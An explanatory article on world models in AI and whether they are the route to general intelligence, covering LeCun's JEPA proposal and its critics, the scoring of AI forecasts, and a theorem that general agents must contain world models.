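# World models, artificial general intelligence and the record of AI forecasts

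## What is meant by a world model, general intelligence and a failed forecast

In artificial intelligence (AI), a world model is a component or body of knowledge that a system uses to predict how its environment will change, especially in response to its own actions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Some researchers think AGI will come only through work on world models. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* lists three prominent figures who consider such models essential to truly intelligent systems: Yann LeCun, who long led fundamental AI research at Meta, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Yoshua Bengio of the Mila institute in Quebec. Others expect AGI to grow out of large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. LLMs first learn to predict the next piece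 of text and usually get further training on tasks, images and tool use. Both expectations are forecasts, and forecasts about AI have often been wrong, with some predicting advances too early and others too late.

### From Craik to learned simulators

In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and can use it to try out alternatives before acting. He thought calculating machines could also parallel outside events. Early AI researchers adopted this idea and wrote the models by hand. SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s, answered questions about toy blocks on a table, such as whether a pyramid can support a block. *Business World Model* (2026) describes how Fikes and Nilsson, in 1971, encoded each action as an operator with preconditions and effects, so that planning became a search through the changes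 of state those operators allowed. Handmade models did not work in more realistic settings. Quanta Magazine recounts that by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them and declared that "the world is its own best model".

The idea survived in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1990–91 combined real experience, model learning, planning and acting in one loop. Jürgen Schmidhuber described a controller with an added module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions, and he already called this module the world model. Ha and Schmidhuber revived the scheme with deep neural networks in *World Models* (2018). According to Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), these networks learned compact representations of an environment's layout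 and how it changes over time, and an agent could then train entirely inside the simulation that the networks generated.

Since then the name has spread to game-playing agents, robot controllers and video generators. In January 2026 Google released Project Genie, which turns a picture or a short text into an interactive scene. Mint's *AI tools are being prepared for the physical world* reports Google's view that household robots and self-driving cars will depend on such tools. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Brodsky in *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* that AI has used world models since the 1950s and that several of its subfields depend on them entirely.

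### States, actions and transitions

Suppose a robot arm can push a cup that stands 8 centimetres from the edge of a table. The state, *s*, is everything about the scene that affects what happens next, including the cup's distance from the edge, whether it is upright and how full it is. An action, *a*, is something the robot can do, such as pushing the cup 5 or 10 centimetres towards the edge. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, writes it as *p*(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ). For the 5-centimetre push, it might assign 95% probability to "upright, 3 centimetres from the edge" and 5% to "lying on its side". For the 10-centimetre push, it would assign nearly all the probability to "on the floor". A system that has learned a good approximation of this function has a world model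 in the strict sense. It can feed each predicted state back into the model to predict a whole sequence, called a rollout. The robot can use a rollout to work out, without touching the cup, that two 5-centimetre pushes would also send it to the floor.

A reward function, separate from the transition function, sets the goal by scoring states and actions. The short push scores higher if the task is to bring the cup within someone's reach, and the long push scores higher if the task is to drop rubbish into a bin below the edge. The agent can use the same transition function for both tasks. Oh treats this reuse as a step towards more general intelligence, because an agent that learns only from reward on one task may have to start from scratch on the next.

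Real robots seldom observe the full state of their environment. An opaque cup looks the same on camera whether it is full or empty, so the robot must infer what it cannot see from its past observations and actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) therefore distinguishes the true state of the environment from the summary that a learned model computes from this history, and the two need not correspond one to one.

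### Kinds of model, and agents without one

A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on the agent's observations. A model-based agent uses a transition function to plan or to improve its policy. A model-free agent learns the policy directly from experience, or learns how much reward to expect from each choice, without building a transition function. It might learn to push the cup gently because hard pushes have led to less reward, but it has no part that can predict where a harder push would send the cup.

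A model-free agent may still contain some knowledge of its surroundings. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) mentions model-free navigation agents in which researchers report finding something like an internal map. This leads to a distinction between an explicit world model, which designers build as a separate predictive part, and an implicit one, which investigators infer from the behaviour or internal activity of a system that nobody designed to have one.

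Claims about implicit models are hard to pin down, so Li and colleagues propose criteria for them. In their example of a robot vacuum cleaner, the world is a real living room and the model is the robot's position on a simplified floor plan. The control network contains that model if a simple function, for instance a linear one, can read the position off the network's internal activity. The function has to be simple because a very complex one could compute the position itself. For the model to count as learned, an equally simple function must also fail to extract the position directly from the camera's input. Good performance does not show that a network has a model by this standard, since a lookup table could predict every board in tic-tac-toe without modelling the game. The criteria concern only how a network represents the present state, and Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions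 to later work, so a network could meet the criteria and still be unable to predict what a push does to a cup.

Predictive models also differ in what they predict. A generative world model produces the future observations themselves, which for the cup means the next frames of video, including the reflections on the glaze. A latent world model predicts a compressed internal description of the future, which can leave out such detail. LeCun favours the latent kind, and his joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is a design for learning it. Zhu points out that an encoder that gives every scene the same description makes the next description perfectly predictable but gives the agent no information, so designers have to guard against this collapse. Some systems have features of both kinds, such as Dreamer 4, a DeepMind agent that learned the game Minecraft from video. It learns from pixels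 but predicts in an abstract space.

### Disagreement over the term

Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, calls "world model" a buzzword with no agreed definition. Some of the definitions she collects require only an internal representation that simulates aspects of the outside world, while others also require it to preserve causal structure. She finds more use in a scale proposed by Jacob Andreas of MIT, which compares models by which questions they can answer and how much work that takes. She explains it with models of the solar system. A lookup table can answer only the questions stored in it. A map shows which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows their relative positions at other times, and a gravitational simulator can calculate how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were heavier. In *LLMs and World Models, Part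 2* (2025), Mitchell also considers how far a model helps a system adapt to new situations.

Papers that try to settle what a world model is have so far added to the number of definitions. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025) contrasts two of them. The chip maker NVIDIA defines world models as systems that learn an environment's dynamics and generate video. For the researcher Danijar Hafner, who led the Dreamer 4 project, the core is predicting, in latent form, what follows from an action. *OpenWorldLib* (2026) starts from transition, observation and reward models, but notes that many tasks satisfy these formulas without serving the purpose of a world model. *WorldFoundry* (2026) requires a persistent representation of the environment, coherent forward simulation and a response to actions, which rules out generators that only synthesise observations. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*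 (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, treats compressing the physical world's state transitions under limited computing resources as essential and simulation as a by-product. Zhu accepts any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and supports understanding, prediction or decisions.

Under Zhu's definition, it is hard to think of a capable system that lacks a world model, so the claim that AGI needs one adds little. If only an explicit, action-conditioned predictor counts as a world model, the claim is much stronger and could well be false.

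### Three claims in one slogan

"World models lead to AGI" can mean several things. The necessity claim is that no system can be generally intelligent without a world model. The sufficiency claim is that a good enough world model, combined with a planner and goals, would amount to general intelligence. The route claim is that research on explicit world models will reach AGI sooner than extending language models will.

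People in the debate combine these claims differently. In *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese-language article on the field, Hafner comes close to the sufficiency claim, saying that a system that can represent the rules by which the world works is already very close to AGI. LeCun is more cautious in the same article. He doubts that anything unable to foresee the consequences of its actions deserves to be called an agent, but regards the world model as one key part of an intelligent system. *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (Brown University, 2026) reports him telling an audience that LLMs are not the future of AI. Mitchell expects real benefits from world models but doubts that they are sufficient, because current systems also lack metacognition, the ability to judge what they do and do not know.

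The necessity claim can be true while the route claim is false. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, maintains that a network learns a model of the world behind the text by learning to predict the text accurately. If he is right, language models could reach AGI with an implicit world model, and building explicit ones would have been unnecessary. The route claim could also be true while the necessity claim is false. A huge stock of disconnected rules of thumb might in principle match human performance without a world model, yet take far longer to assemble than an explicit model. The sufficiency claim does not imply that world models are a fast route, since a good enough model may be the hardest thing of all to build. It also depends heavily on the words "with a planner". Russell told Brodsky that simple, uniform world models make planning intractable, as if one had to plan a holiday by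 fixing 800 million muscle activations in advance; people manage by using many models at many levels of abstraction.

### What counts as general intelligence

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) require only that a machine match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which leaves out manual work. Legg and Hutter (2007) measure intelligence by the ability to achieve goals across all computable environments, a standard that no human meets.

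Forecasters need a definition of general intelligence that a judge can check. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question on "weakly general" AI, which resolves when a single system can pass a fairly easy conversational test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, score at the 75th percentile on a school mathematics exam and learn an old Atari game within about 100 hours of play. A stricter Metaculus question requires a two-hour adversarial conversation, expert-level exam answers, solutions to programming problems and the assembly of a model car from instructions. Two people who agree on what future machines will do and when could still give "AGI" dates years apart, because one has the weak test in mind and the other the strict one.

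In lecture slides, LeCun (2026) says that the term general intelligence "makes no sense", because human intelligence is highly specialised. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, uses Magnus Carlsen as an example. Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, but he is weak compared with programs that are not especially hard to write, and he seems brilliant only because we compare him with other people. Hassabis and Elon Musk reply that this confuses general with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and data, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

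The objection counts against the name, and against definitions as broad as Legg and Hutter's. It matters little for forecasts that use human performance as the yardstick, because a judge can compare a machine with people without deciding whether people are general. A more serious problem for forecasters, also raised in the paper, is that OpenAI's wording cannot be assessed, because a tester would have to check an ever-growing set of tasks. The proposed replacement, superhuman adaptable intelligence, emphasizes how fast a system learns new tasks. But such a system must also be able to exceed humans at anything important that they do, and somebody would still have to decide what is important.

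### How a forecast can fail

The simplest failed forecasts give a date that is too early or too late. A milestone is a stated achievement whose date people forecast, such as a computer beating the world chess champion in a match. IBM's Deep Blue did this in May 1997, so anyone who predicted it by 1970 or ruled it out before 2010 was wrong.

Until a milestone is reached, only forecasts that placed it too early can be shown to be wrong. "AGI by 2000" has failed on any demanding definition, but "no AGI before 2100" cannot fail until AGI arrives. A tally of failed AGI dates will therefore show an excess of early ones, even if the sceptics are just as wrong. The tally also depends on how AGI is defined. Goldfeder and colleagues cite writers who hold that AGI already exists, and in those writers' view some of the "early" forecasts came true.

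Other predictions are too vague to score. In the late 1950s the New York Times wrote that the perceptron, an early neural network, would one day walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. The newspaper gave no deadline and no test for consciousness.

A forecast can also be overconfident, but this shows only over many forecasts. If an event given a 90% chance does not happen, the forecaster has not been refuted, because one in ten such events should fail to happen. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance occur.

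The usual measure for single forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If an event does not happen, a forecaster who gave it 90% scores 0.9² = 0.81, and one who gave it 10% scores 0.1² = 0.01. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. (Brier's original version adds up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles all these numbers.) Because the error is squared, forecasters who overstate their confidence worsen their expected score. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70% and 0.30 by saying 100%.

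The score also reflects how well a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones, which calibration does not measure. Suppose five of ten events happen. Anna gives every event 50%. Ben gives 80% to five events, four of which happen, and 20% to the other five, one of which happens. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Anna's average is 0.25 and Ben's is 0.16, because he could partly tell which events would happen. Such averages are comparable only when people answer the same questions, because a forecaster who sticks to near-certainties will score better than one who takes on hard cases, even if neither knows much.

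## The arguments for and against world models as the route to general intelligence

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes a design that is central to much of the debate. LeCun wrote it as a position paper five months before the release of ChatGPT, and says in it that almost none of its ideas are new. He starts by noting that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, whereas the self-driving systems of the time had gone through millions of trials in simulation and still drove less reliably. LeCun suggests that the teenager already has a world model before the first lesson, so she knows that a car entering a bend too fast will skid and doesn't have to find out by trying.

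### LeCun's architecture

The proposed agent has six modules. The perception module estimates the current state of the world from the sensors. The world model estimates what the sensors miss and predicts which states a sequence of actions would produce. The cost module rates each state with a single number, which LeCun calls energy or discomfort. Designers permanently fix one part of this module, for example to assign high discomfort to damage or an empty battery, and another part, the critic, learns to predict future discomfort. An actor proposes actions, a short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for the current task.

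The robot and the cup show how these parts plan together. The cup is again 8 centimetres from the edge, but the target is now 2 centimetres from the edge, and the arm can push the cup up to 5 centimetres at a time. Suppose a state has a cost of 1 for every centimetre between the cup and its target, and 100 if the cup is on the floor. The actor first proposes two 5-centimetre pushes. The world model predicts that the cup will be 3 centimetres from the edge after the first push and on the floor after the second, so the cost module adds 1 and 100 to get 101. The actor then proposes a second push of only 1 centimetre. The model now predicts 3 centimetres and then 2, for a total cost of 1, the lowest available. The arm makes the first push only, and the agent checks the cup's position. If the cup has slid half a centimetre too far, the agent makes a new plan from there.

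Every module is differentiable, so the system can calculate how a small change to any action would change the total cost, and can improve a plan without trying changes at random. Control engineers have used this kind of loop since the 1950s and call it model-predictive control. LeCun's version differs in that the agent learns the model and part of the cost.

He calls this kind of planning Mode 2, after the slow, deliberate "System 2" in Daniel Kahneman's psychology. It takes a lot of computation, and since the agent has only one world model, it can plan for only one task at a time. In Mode 1, a policy picks an action directly from the perceived state. The agent can train this policy to reproduce the actions it found by planning, much like a learner driver's careful reasoning turns into habit.

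Russell's example of a holiday showed that nobody could plan a long journey muscle by muscle. LeCun's solution is a stack of models in which the upper levels predict further ahead but in less detail. His slides of April 2026 give the example of a traveller in an office at New York University who wants to get to Paris. The upper level plans in terms of distance to Paris and sets reaching the airport as the goal for the level below, which works out how to get down to the street and find a taxi. In 2022 LeCun described hierarchical planning as a largely unsolved problem.

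The world model predicts in latent space because most of what a camera records does not matter. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a driver, who needs to anticipate the other cars but not the position of every leaf on the roadside trees. In the notation of LeCun (2025), a JEPA encodes an observation *x* and a later observation *y* as Enc(*x*) and Enc(*y*), and a predictor estimates Enc(*y*) from Enc(*x*) and the action *a*. The encoder can omit details such as the leaves. For uncertainty that does matter, such as whether the car ahead will turn left or right at a fork, the predictor can take an extra variable *z*, whose values represent the different possibilities.

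Training a JEPA has four aims. Enc(*x*) should keep as much information as possible about *x*, and Enc(*y*) about *y*, which prevents the collapse that Zhu warns of. Enc(*y*) should be easy to predict from Enc(*x*), and *z* should carry as little information as possible, because the predictor could otherwise get Enc(*y*) directly from *z*. LeCun wants machines to learn mainly by watching because that gives them far more information than reward does. In *A Path Towards Human-Level AI* (2022), he estimated that an occasional reward supplies a few bits and a human label between 10 and 10,000, while predicting parts of a video supplies millions.

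### Acting well requires predicting consequences

LeCun's most general argument is that a generally intelligent agent must be able to predict the effects of its actions, because it will meet new situations where it cannot rely on what worked before. According to his 2026 slides, language-based agents map a state straight to an action and have "no way to imagine the effect of actions". If both claims are right, these agents cannot be generally intelligent. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reports LeCun saying that he "cannot imagine" building agentic systems without this foresight. In the lecture that Brown University covered, LeCun also said that acting without it might be dangerous.

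The premise about language models is the weak one. A model that goes straight from a prompt to an action may still have a predictor in its network, as Sutskever supposes, and a theorem implies that one could extract such a predictor from the behaviour of agents that can reach many different multi-step goals. A language model can also write out a prediction before it acts, for example that pushing the cup 10 centimetres would send it to the floor, and then choose a shorter push.

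LeCun's own design also weakens the premise. A Mode 1 policy that has learned from the results of planning benefits from foresight, even though it runs no world model when it acts. So a system without a separate predictive module does not necessarily act blindly. LeCun could answer that such a policy works only in situations similar to those the planning covered, and that a new situation requires fresh simulation. But then the question is how well language models predict in unfamiliar circumstances, which has to be tested.

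In 2022 he made a stronger claim, that giving such models a goal on the fly was "essentially impossible". People now give coding agents goals this way, for example by asking them to fix a bug.

### Text carries too little information

LeCun also compares the data that a language model learns from with the data that reaches a small child. His 2026 slides give these figures:

- Text: 3 × 10¹³ tokens × 3 bytes per token = 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes.
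- Sight: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million optic nerve fibres × 1 byte per second = 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence, based on a comparison between a language model's training text and what a child sees. The text comes to about 2 × 10¹³ words, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read at 250 words a minute for nine hours a day. A child takes in as many bytes through the eyes by the age of about three. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun was still making the comparison in July 2026.

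The multiplication is correct, but the conclusion does not follow. If the two totals are about equal, the amount of data cannot explain why a child learns to clear a table and a language model does not. LeCun also has to assume that the child's data contain something text lacks. He made that claim in 2022, writing that much common-sense knowledge comes from dealing with the physical world and appears in no text. This is plausible but hard to check, because text may imply a fact that nobody has written down. LeCun once thought that no language model could learn from text that an object resting on a table moves when the table does, but later models had no trouble with it.

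The totals also depend on whether one counts redundant data. A child sees nearly the same thing from one moment to the next, and her two eyes see nearly the same scene. *Data-hungry World Models*, from the French data protection authority CNIL, describes sensory data as richer than text but redundant. If only one byte in a hundred were new to the child, she would have received about 10¹² bytes of new data, roughly an eightieth of the text. Text is redundant too, though surely less so. But a system that learns to predict one part of its input from another needs some redundancy, and could learn nothing from pure noise, which has none.

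According to LeCun's slides, V-JEPA 2, a latent model from Meta, trained on a million hours of video, over 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. LeCun presents good results from it, including some in robot planning, but it is very far from having the abilities of a four-year-old, so a large volume of visual data is not enough to produce them. A child also has a body and chooses what to touch and where to look. CNIL notes that world models need data linking perceptions to actions, which developers get from video games, robot simulations and recordings of physical interaction.

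People born blind grow up fully intelligent without any of the 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data. Brodsky reports LeCun's answer that blind children get their data through touch. For his comparison to hold, the skin would have to deliver about as much data as the optic nerves do. If it delivered a tenth as much, a blind four-year-old would have learned from about an eighth of the language model's data. That would suggest that how people learn matters more than how much data they get. It would not show that text alone is enough, since blind children also learn what happens to objects when they handle them.

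### Errors compound in word-by-word generation

Since 2023 LeCun has argued in talks that producing text one token at a time has a built-in flaw. If each token has a probability *e* of making the answer wrong, these errors are independent, and the model can never correct them, then the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* = 0.001, that chance is about 90% for 100 tokens, 37% for 1,000 tokens and 1 in 22,000 for 10,000 tokens.

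This result depends on assuming that errors are independent and that the model can't correct them. Errors may instead cluster. Suppose a model answers ten tasks in 1,000 tokens each, misunderstands one and makes ten errors in that answer, but makes none in the other nine. Its average error rate is still 0.001 per token, yet it succeeds 90% of the time. Correction also raises the success rate. If a model with the same initial error rate repairs 90% of its errors, its effective rate falls to 0.0001, and it produces 1,000 tokens without a lasting error about 90% of the time. If it repairs 99%, it does so about 99% of the time.

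LeCun accepts in his 2026 slides that AI can win at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A proof there can be many hundreds of words long, and one false step may invalidate it. Systems that write correct proofs of this length must make very few errors per token, correct many of their errors, or both.

World models have the same problem, because mistakes can build up over a long rollout. The 2026 slides describe a rollout as applying the model "auto-regressively", which is also the standard term for generating text token by token. LeCun proposes looking at the world again after each action and making long-range plans at a coarse level. These are good remedies, but a language-based agent can use them too. It can write an outline first, run its code, read the error message and try again. The argument is therefore a reason to want feedback from the world, but hardly a reason to prefer one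 kind of predictor to the other.

### Continuous, noisy data defeat next-token methods

A language model represents uncertainty by giving a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which is possible because the vocabulary is finite, often around 100,000 tokens. A greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions, and no system could give each of them a probability. If a system is instead trained to make one prediction and penalised for its squared error, it learns to predict the average of all the plausible futures. For a ball that may roll left or right, the average is a picture with two faint balls. In slides from April 2022, LeCun gave this as the reason predicted video is blurry, and added that a generative model has to predict every detail of the world. In 2025 he concluded that generative prediction works only for text and other discrete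 data.

But a language model also faces more possibilities than it could list, about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ for a string of 1,000 tokens, and it handles them by predicting one token after another. In multimodal training, developers cut images, sound and video into pieces and train a model on them together with text. They can also have a model sample one plausible future at a time, so that the ball rolls either left or right. LeCun's 2022 position paper lists methods of this kind that had reduced the blur, and the blurry examples in his 2026 slides come from 2016 papers. LeCun is wrong if he means that generative models cannot produce convincing video. Quartz describes Genie 3, from Google DeepMind, as a generator of photorealistic virtual worlds in which AI agents can learn by trial and error.

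They may still learn too little about how the world works, or put too much effort into irrelevant detail. CNIL's *From language models to world models* describes multimodal language models as able to grasp some physical regularities but prone to inconsistent reasoning. Vincent Sitzmann of MIT recalls that early attempts to fine-tune language models for robots "kind of worked, but not really", and he too blames the shortcomings on the difference between continuous data and discrete text. Yet MIT CSAIL's *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, which reports his remarks, presents generative video models as a promising start.

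Other advocates of world models reject LeCun's conclusion. *Critiques of World Models* (Xing, Deng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a generative architecture that works at several levels and mixes continuous and discrete representations. *PAN* (2025) presents a world model that follows this proposal. The paper discusses LeCun's objection that reconstructing future observations in full is intractable and wasteful, but keeps the generative approach. The objection was not aimed only at language models, and if it is sound, it also counts against most of the products that companies now sell as world models.

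### Whether a good world model would be enough

Even if all four arguments succeeded, they would show only that AGI needs a world model or would benefit from one, not that a world model is sufficient. AGI would also need goals and a planner. *PAN* separates the world model from the agent model because the world model learns by reducing its prediction errors, while the agent model learns from reward for reaching goals. LeCun's design has a similar division, with a cost module that contains the drives and an actor that proposes actions.

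Much of the difficulty may lie in these other parts, and LeCun's proposal leaves a good part of general intelligence unexplained. He calls the configurator the "most mysterious" element. It is supposed to break a complex task into subgoals, but he leaves open how it could learn to do so. He describes the short-term memory as "somewhat fuzzy", and warns that finding the best sequence of actions may be very hard in practice even when every module is differentiable. He also did not know whether anyone could train a hierarchical JEPA from video.

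Giving an existing agent a simulator does not solve the planning problem either. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) tested agents that could consult a world model before acting. The agents hesitated, over-analysed, misinterpreted the simulations and had trouble distinguishing imagined events from real ones. Better training might fix this, and the paper suggests several methods. For now, the results are evidence that using foresight is a skill of its own.

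*Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) raises a deeper objection, arguing that human understanding goes beyond what a world model captures. It defines a world model as an internal representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. One of its examples is Douglas Hofstadter's imaginary computer made of dominoes that stand up again after falling. Someone lays 641 dominoes in an input row and tips the first. The network then tests whether 641 has a divisor other than 1 and itself, and a particular row falls if it does. That row never falls. With a world model, one can trace the cause from domino to domino and find that no falling neighbour ever reached the row. A person who understands the machine would instead say that the row stays standing because 641 is prime.

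One can reply that the world model should include primality among its states. Gupta and Pruthi object that if any concept may count as a state, the claim that understanding means having a world model explains little and becomes hard to refute. Their objection is fair, but it does not refute LeCun, whose models predict abstract descriptions and need not track individual dominoes. A latent model that had to predict the outcome for many different inputs might well learn to represent divisibility, since that would be easier than simulating every domino. It is unclear whether the model could then give primality as the reason for the outcome.

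Their second example, about mathematical proof, is harder to answer in this way. In 1990 Don Zagier published a one-sentence proof that every prime which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares. For such a prime *p*, the proof uses all triples (*x*, *y*, *z*) of positive whole numbers with *x*² + 4*yz* = *p*. Zagier gives a rule that pairs off these triples and leaves exactly one unpaired, so their number is odd. Swapping *y* and *z* pairs them differently. Because the number is odd, this must also leave some triple unpaired, which can happen only if *y* = *z*. Then *p* = *x*² + (2*y*)². For *p* = 13 the triples are (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1), and the last of them gives 13 = 3² + 2².

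A system that represents a proof as a series of states can check that each step follows from the one before. Gupta and Pruthi say that these checks would not show why anyone would choose the set of triples in Zagier's proof, or which step contains the key idea. Many mathematicians can easily verify this proof but struggle to understand it. Similarly, someone can picture electrons jumping between the fixed orbits of Niels Bohr's atom without knowing that Bohr introduced the jumps to explain why atoms emit light only at certain sharp frequencies. On Karl Popper's view, which Gupta and Pruthi adopt here, that person does not understand the theory.

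Gupta and Pruthi do not claim that AI cannot understand, and they acknowledge choosing the cases that make their point most clearly. But those cases matter if AGI is defined as covering most intellectual tasks, because people's intellectual tasks include explaining a proof and seeing what problem a theory solves. A simulator with goals and a search procedure would have to do both. It might learn to, but no one, including LeCun, has shown how.

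### Who holds which view

Critics of language models share a complaint but disagree about much else. LeCun said at Davos in January 2026 that the AI industry had become "completely LLM-pilled". In his slides from that April, he advises anyone interested in human-level AI not to work on language models at all. He does not promise quick results from the alternative. He said at Brown that in five years researchers might at best be convinced that they are on a good path, because AI has always turned out to be harder than people thought.

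Fei-Fei Li, who founded World Labs, also thinks AI needs to understand space and physical things, which text alone does not teach it. But her company's product, Marble, generates 3D environments that users can explore, and LeCun's slides list world simulators and generative models among the things world models should not be.

Sutton objects to LLMs for a different reason. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called them a dead end because they learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen, and because they have no goals of their own in the world. He wants agents that keep learning from their own experience. Such an agent would have a model of how actions change the world, a policy, a way of perceiving the current state and an estimate of future reward. Reward is central to Sutton's approach, whereas LeCun recommends in his slides abandoning reinforcement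 learning except where planning fails. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long complained that language models do not build reliable models of the world. In a 2019 book that LeCun's position paper cites, he and Ernest Davis argued for adding built-in mechanisms for manipulating symbols. LeCun hopes to do without them and to treat reasoning as a search for actions that score low on a cost function.

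Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude language models, expects the present approach to go very far. At Davos he predicted that AI models would do the work of all software developers within a year and reach "Nobel-level" scientific research in several fields within two. Kahn reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI thinks we are already beginning to move past AGI towards superintelligence. Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, argued in a 2025 public debate with LeCun that language models understand what they talk about.

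Hassabis is somewhere in between. At Davos, he said current systems were "nowhere near" AGI, gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within the decade, and thought one or two more breakthroughs might be needed. His list of missing capabilities includes learning from a few examples, continual learning, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. A world model might help with planning and with learning from little data, but it would not by itself provide long-term memory. His laboratory develops both the Gemini language models and Genie 3, so he does not have to choose between the two approaches.

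*PAN* combines language models and world models in one system, with a separate planning agent that uses the world model to predict what its actions would do. Work of this kind treats the two as complementary. If it succeeds, it will be hard to say which of them was the route to general intelligence.

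## What has been proved about general agents and world models

LeCun's view that a capable agent must foresee the effects of its actions has a precursor in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem, usually quoted as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does. If the slogan were true in the ordinary sense of "model", it would strongly support the necessity claim.

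*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) explains how little Conant and Ashby's theorem proves about world models. Under several strong assumptions, the theorem shows that a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, which always responds to the same state with the same action. Conant and Ashby interpret this policy as a model in which the actions represent the states, but the policy may prescribe the same action in every state. For example, if one fixed heating setting keeps a building's temperature steadiest, a caretaker who always leaves the heating at that setting would count as a model of the building.

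Rodney Brooks argued the opposite in his 1991 paper *Intelligence without representation*, claiming that all intelligent behaviour can emerge in agents that repeatedly sense and act, without learning explicit representations of the world. Richens and colleagues think later model-free agents, some of which handle a wide range of tasks, have largely confirmed his view, although there is growing evidence that such agents learn implicit models.

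### What the theorem assumes

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether an agent could become general without learning a world model. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current state in full. The agent has at least two actions, the transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. For the robot and the cup, this last condition means the robot can always pick the cup up again and the cup never breaks.

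The simplest goals are to reach a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is a list of these simple goals, or subgoals, that the agent must achieve in order. Its depth *n* is the number of subgoals. A composite goal offers a choice between sequential goals. For example, a maintenance robot may either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

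The failure rate *δ* measures how far the agent may fall short of the best possible policy. If the best policy achieves a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with *δ* = 0.1 must achieve it with probability at least 0.72. The agent must meet this standard for every composite goal up to depth *n*, though the proof uses only a small subset of them. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works internally or how it learned.

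### Reading probabilities off an agent's choices

Suppose a 5-centimetre push leaves the cup upright with probability 0.95, and an observer wants to find this probability by watching which goals the robot pursues. The observer lets the robot choose between two goals. The first is to raise its arm and then leave the cup upright at most *k* times in 20 pushes. The second is to lower its arm and then leave the cup upright more than *k* times in 20 pushes. The robot puts the cup back after each push. Since the pushes are the same either way, the robot can do well only by choosing the goal with the more likely outcome, and its first movement reveals its choice.

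For *k* = 18, "more than 18" has a probability of 0.74 and "at most 18" has a probability of 0.26, so a perfect agent lowers its arm. For *k* = 19, "at most 19" has a probability of 0.64, so the agent raises its arm. The observer sees the switch at 19 and estimates the probability as 19/20 = 0.95.

A less reliable agent makes the estimate less precise. With *δ* = 0.5, the robot may choose an alternative that is only half as likely as the better one. It could therefore still lower its arm at *k* = 19, where the probabilities are 0.36 and 0.64, and not switch until *k* = 20, which would give an estimate of 1. But it could not choose wrongly at *k* = 18, because 0.26 is less than half of 0.74.

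An observer who repeats this for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole transition function. If *P* is a true transition probability and *P̂* the estimate, Theorem 1 guarantees that

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

The term *n* − 1 appears because *N* attempts require a goal of depth 2*N* + 1, with one subgoal for the opening move and two for each attempt. For *P* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 at *n* = 50 and 0.033 at *n* = 500. Even for an agent with *δ* = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, the error in *P* would be at most about 0.033 if the agent met this standard to a depth of about 4,500.

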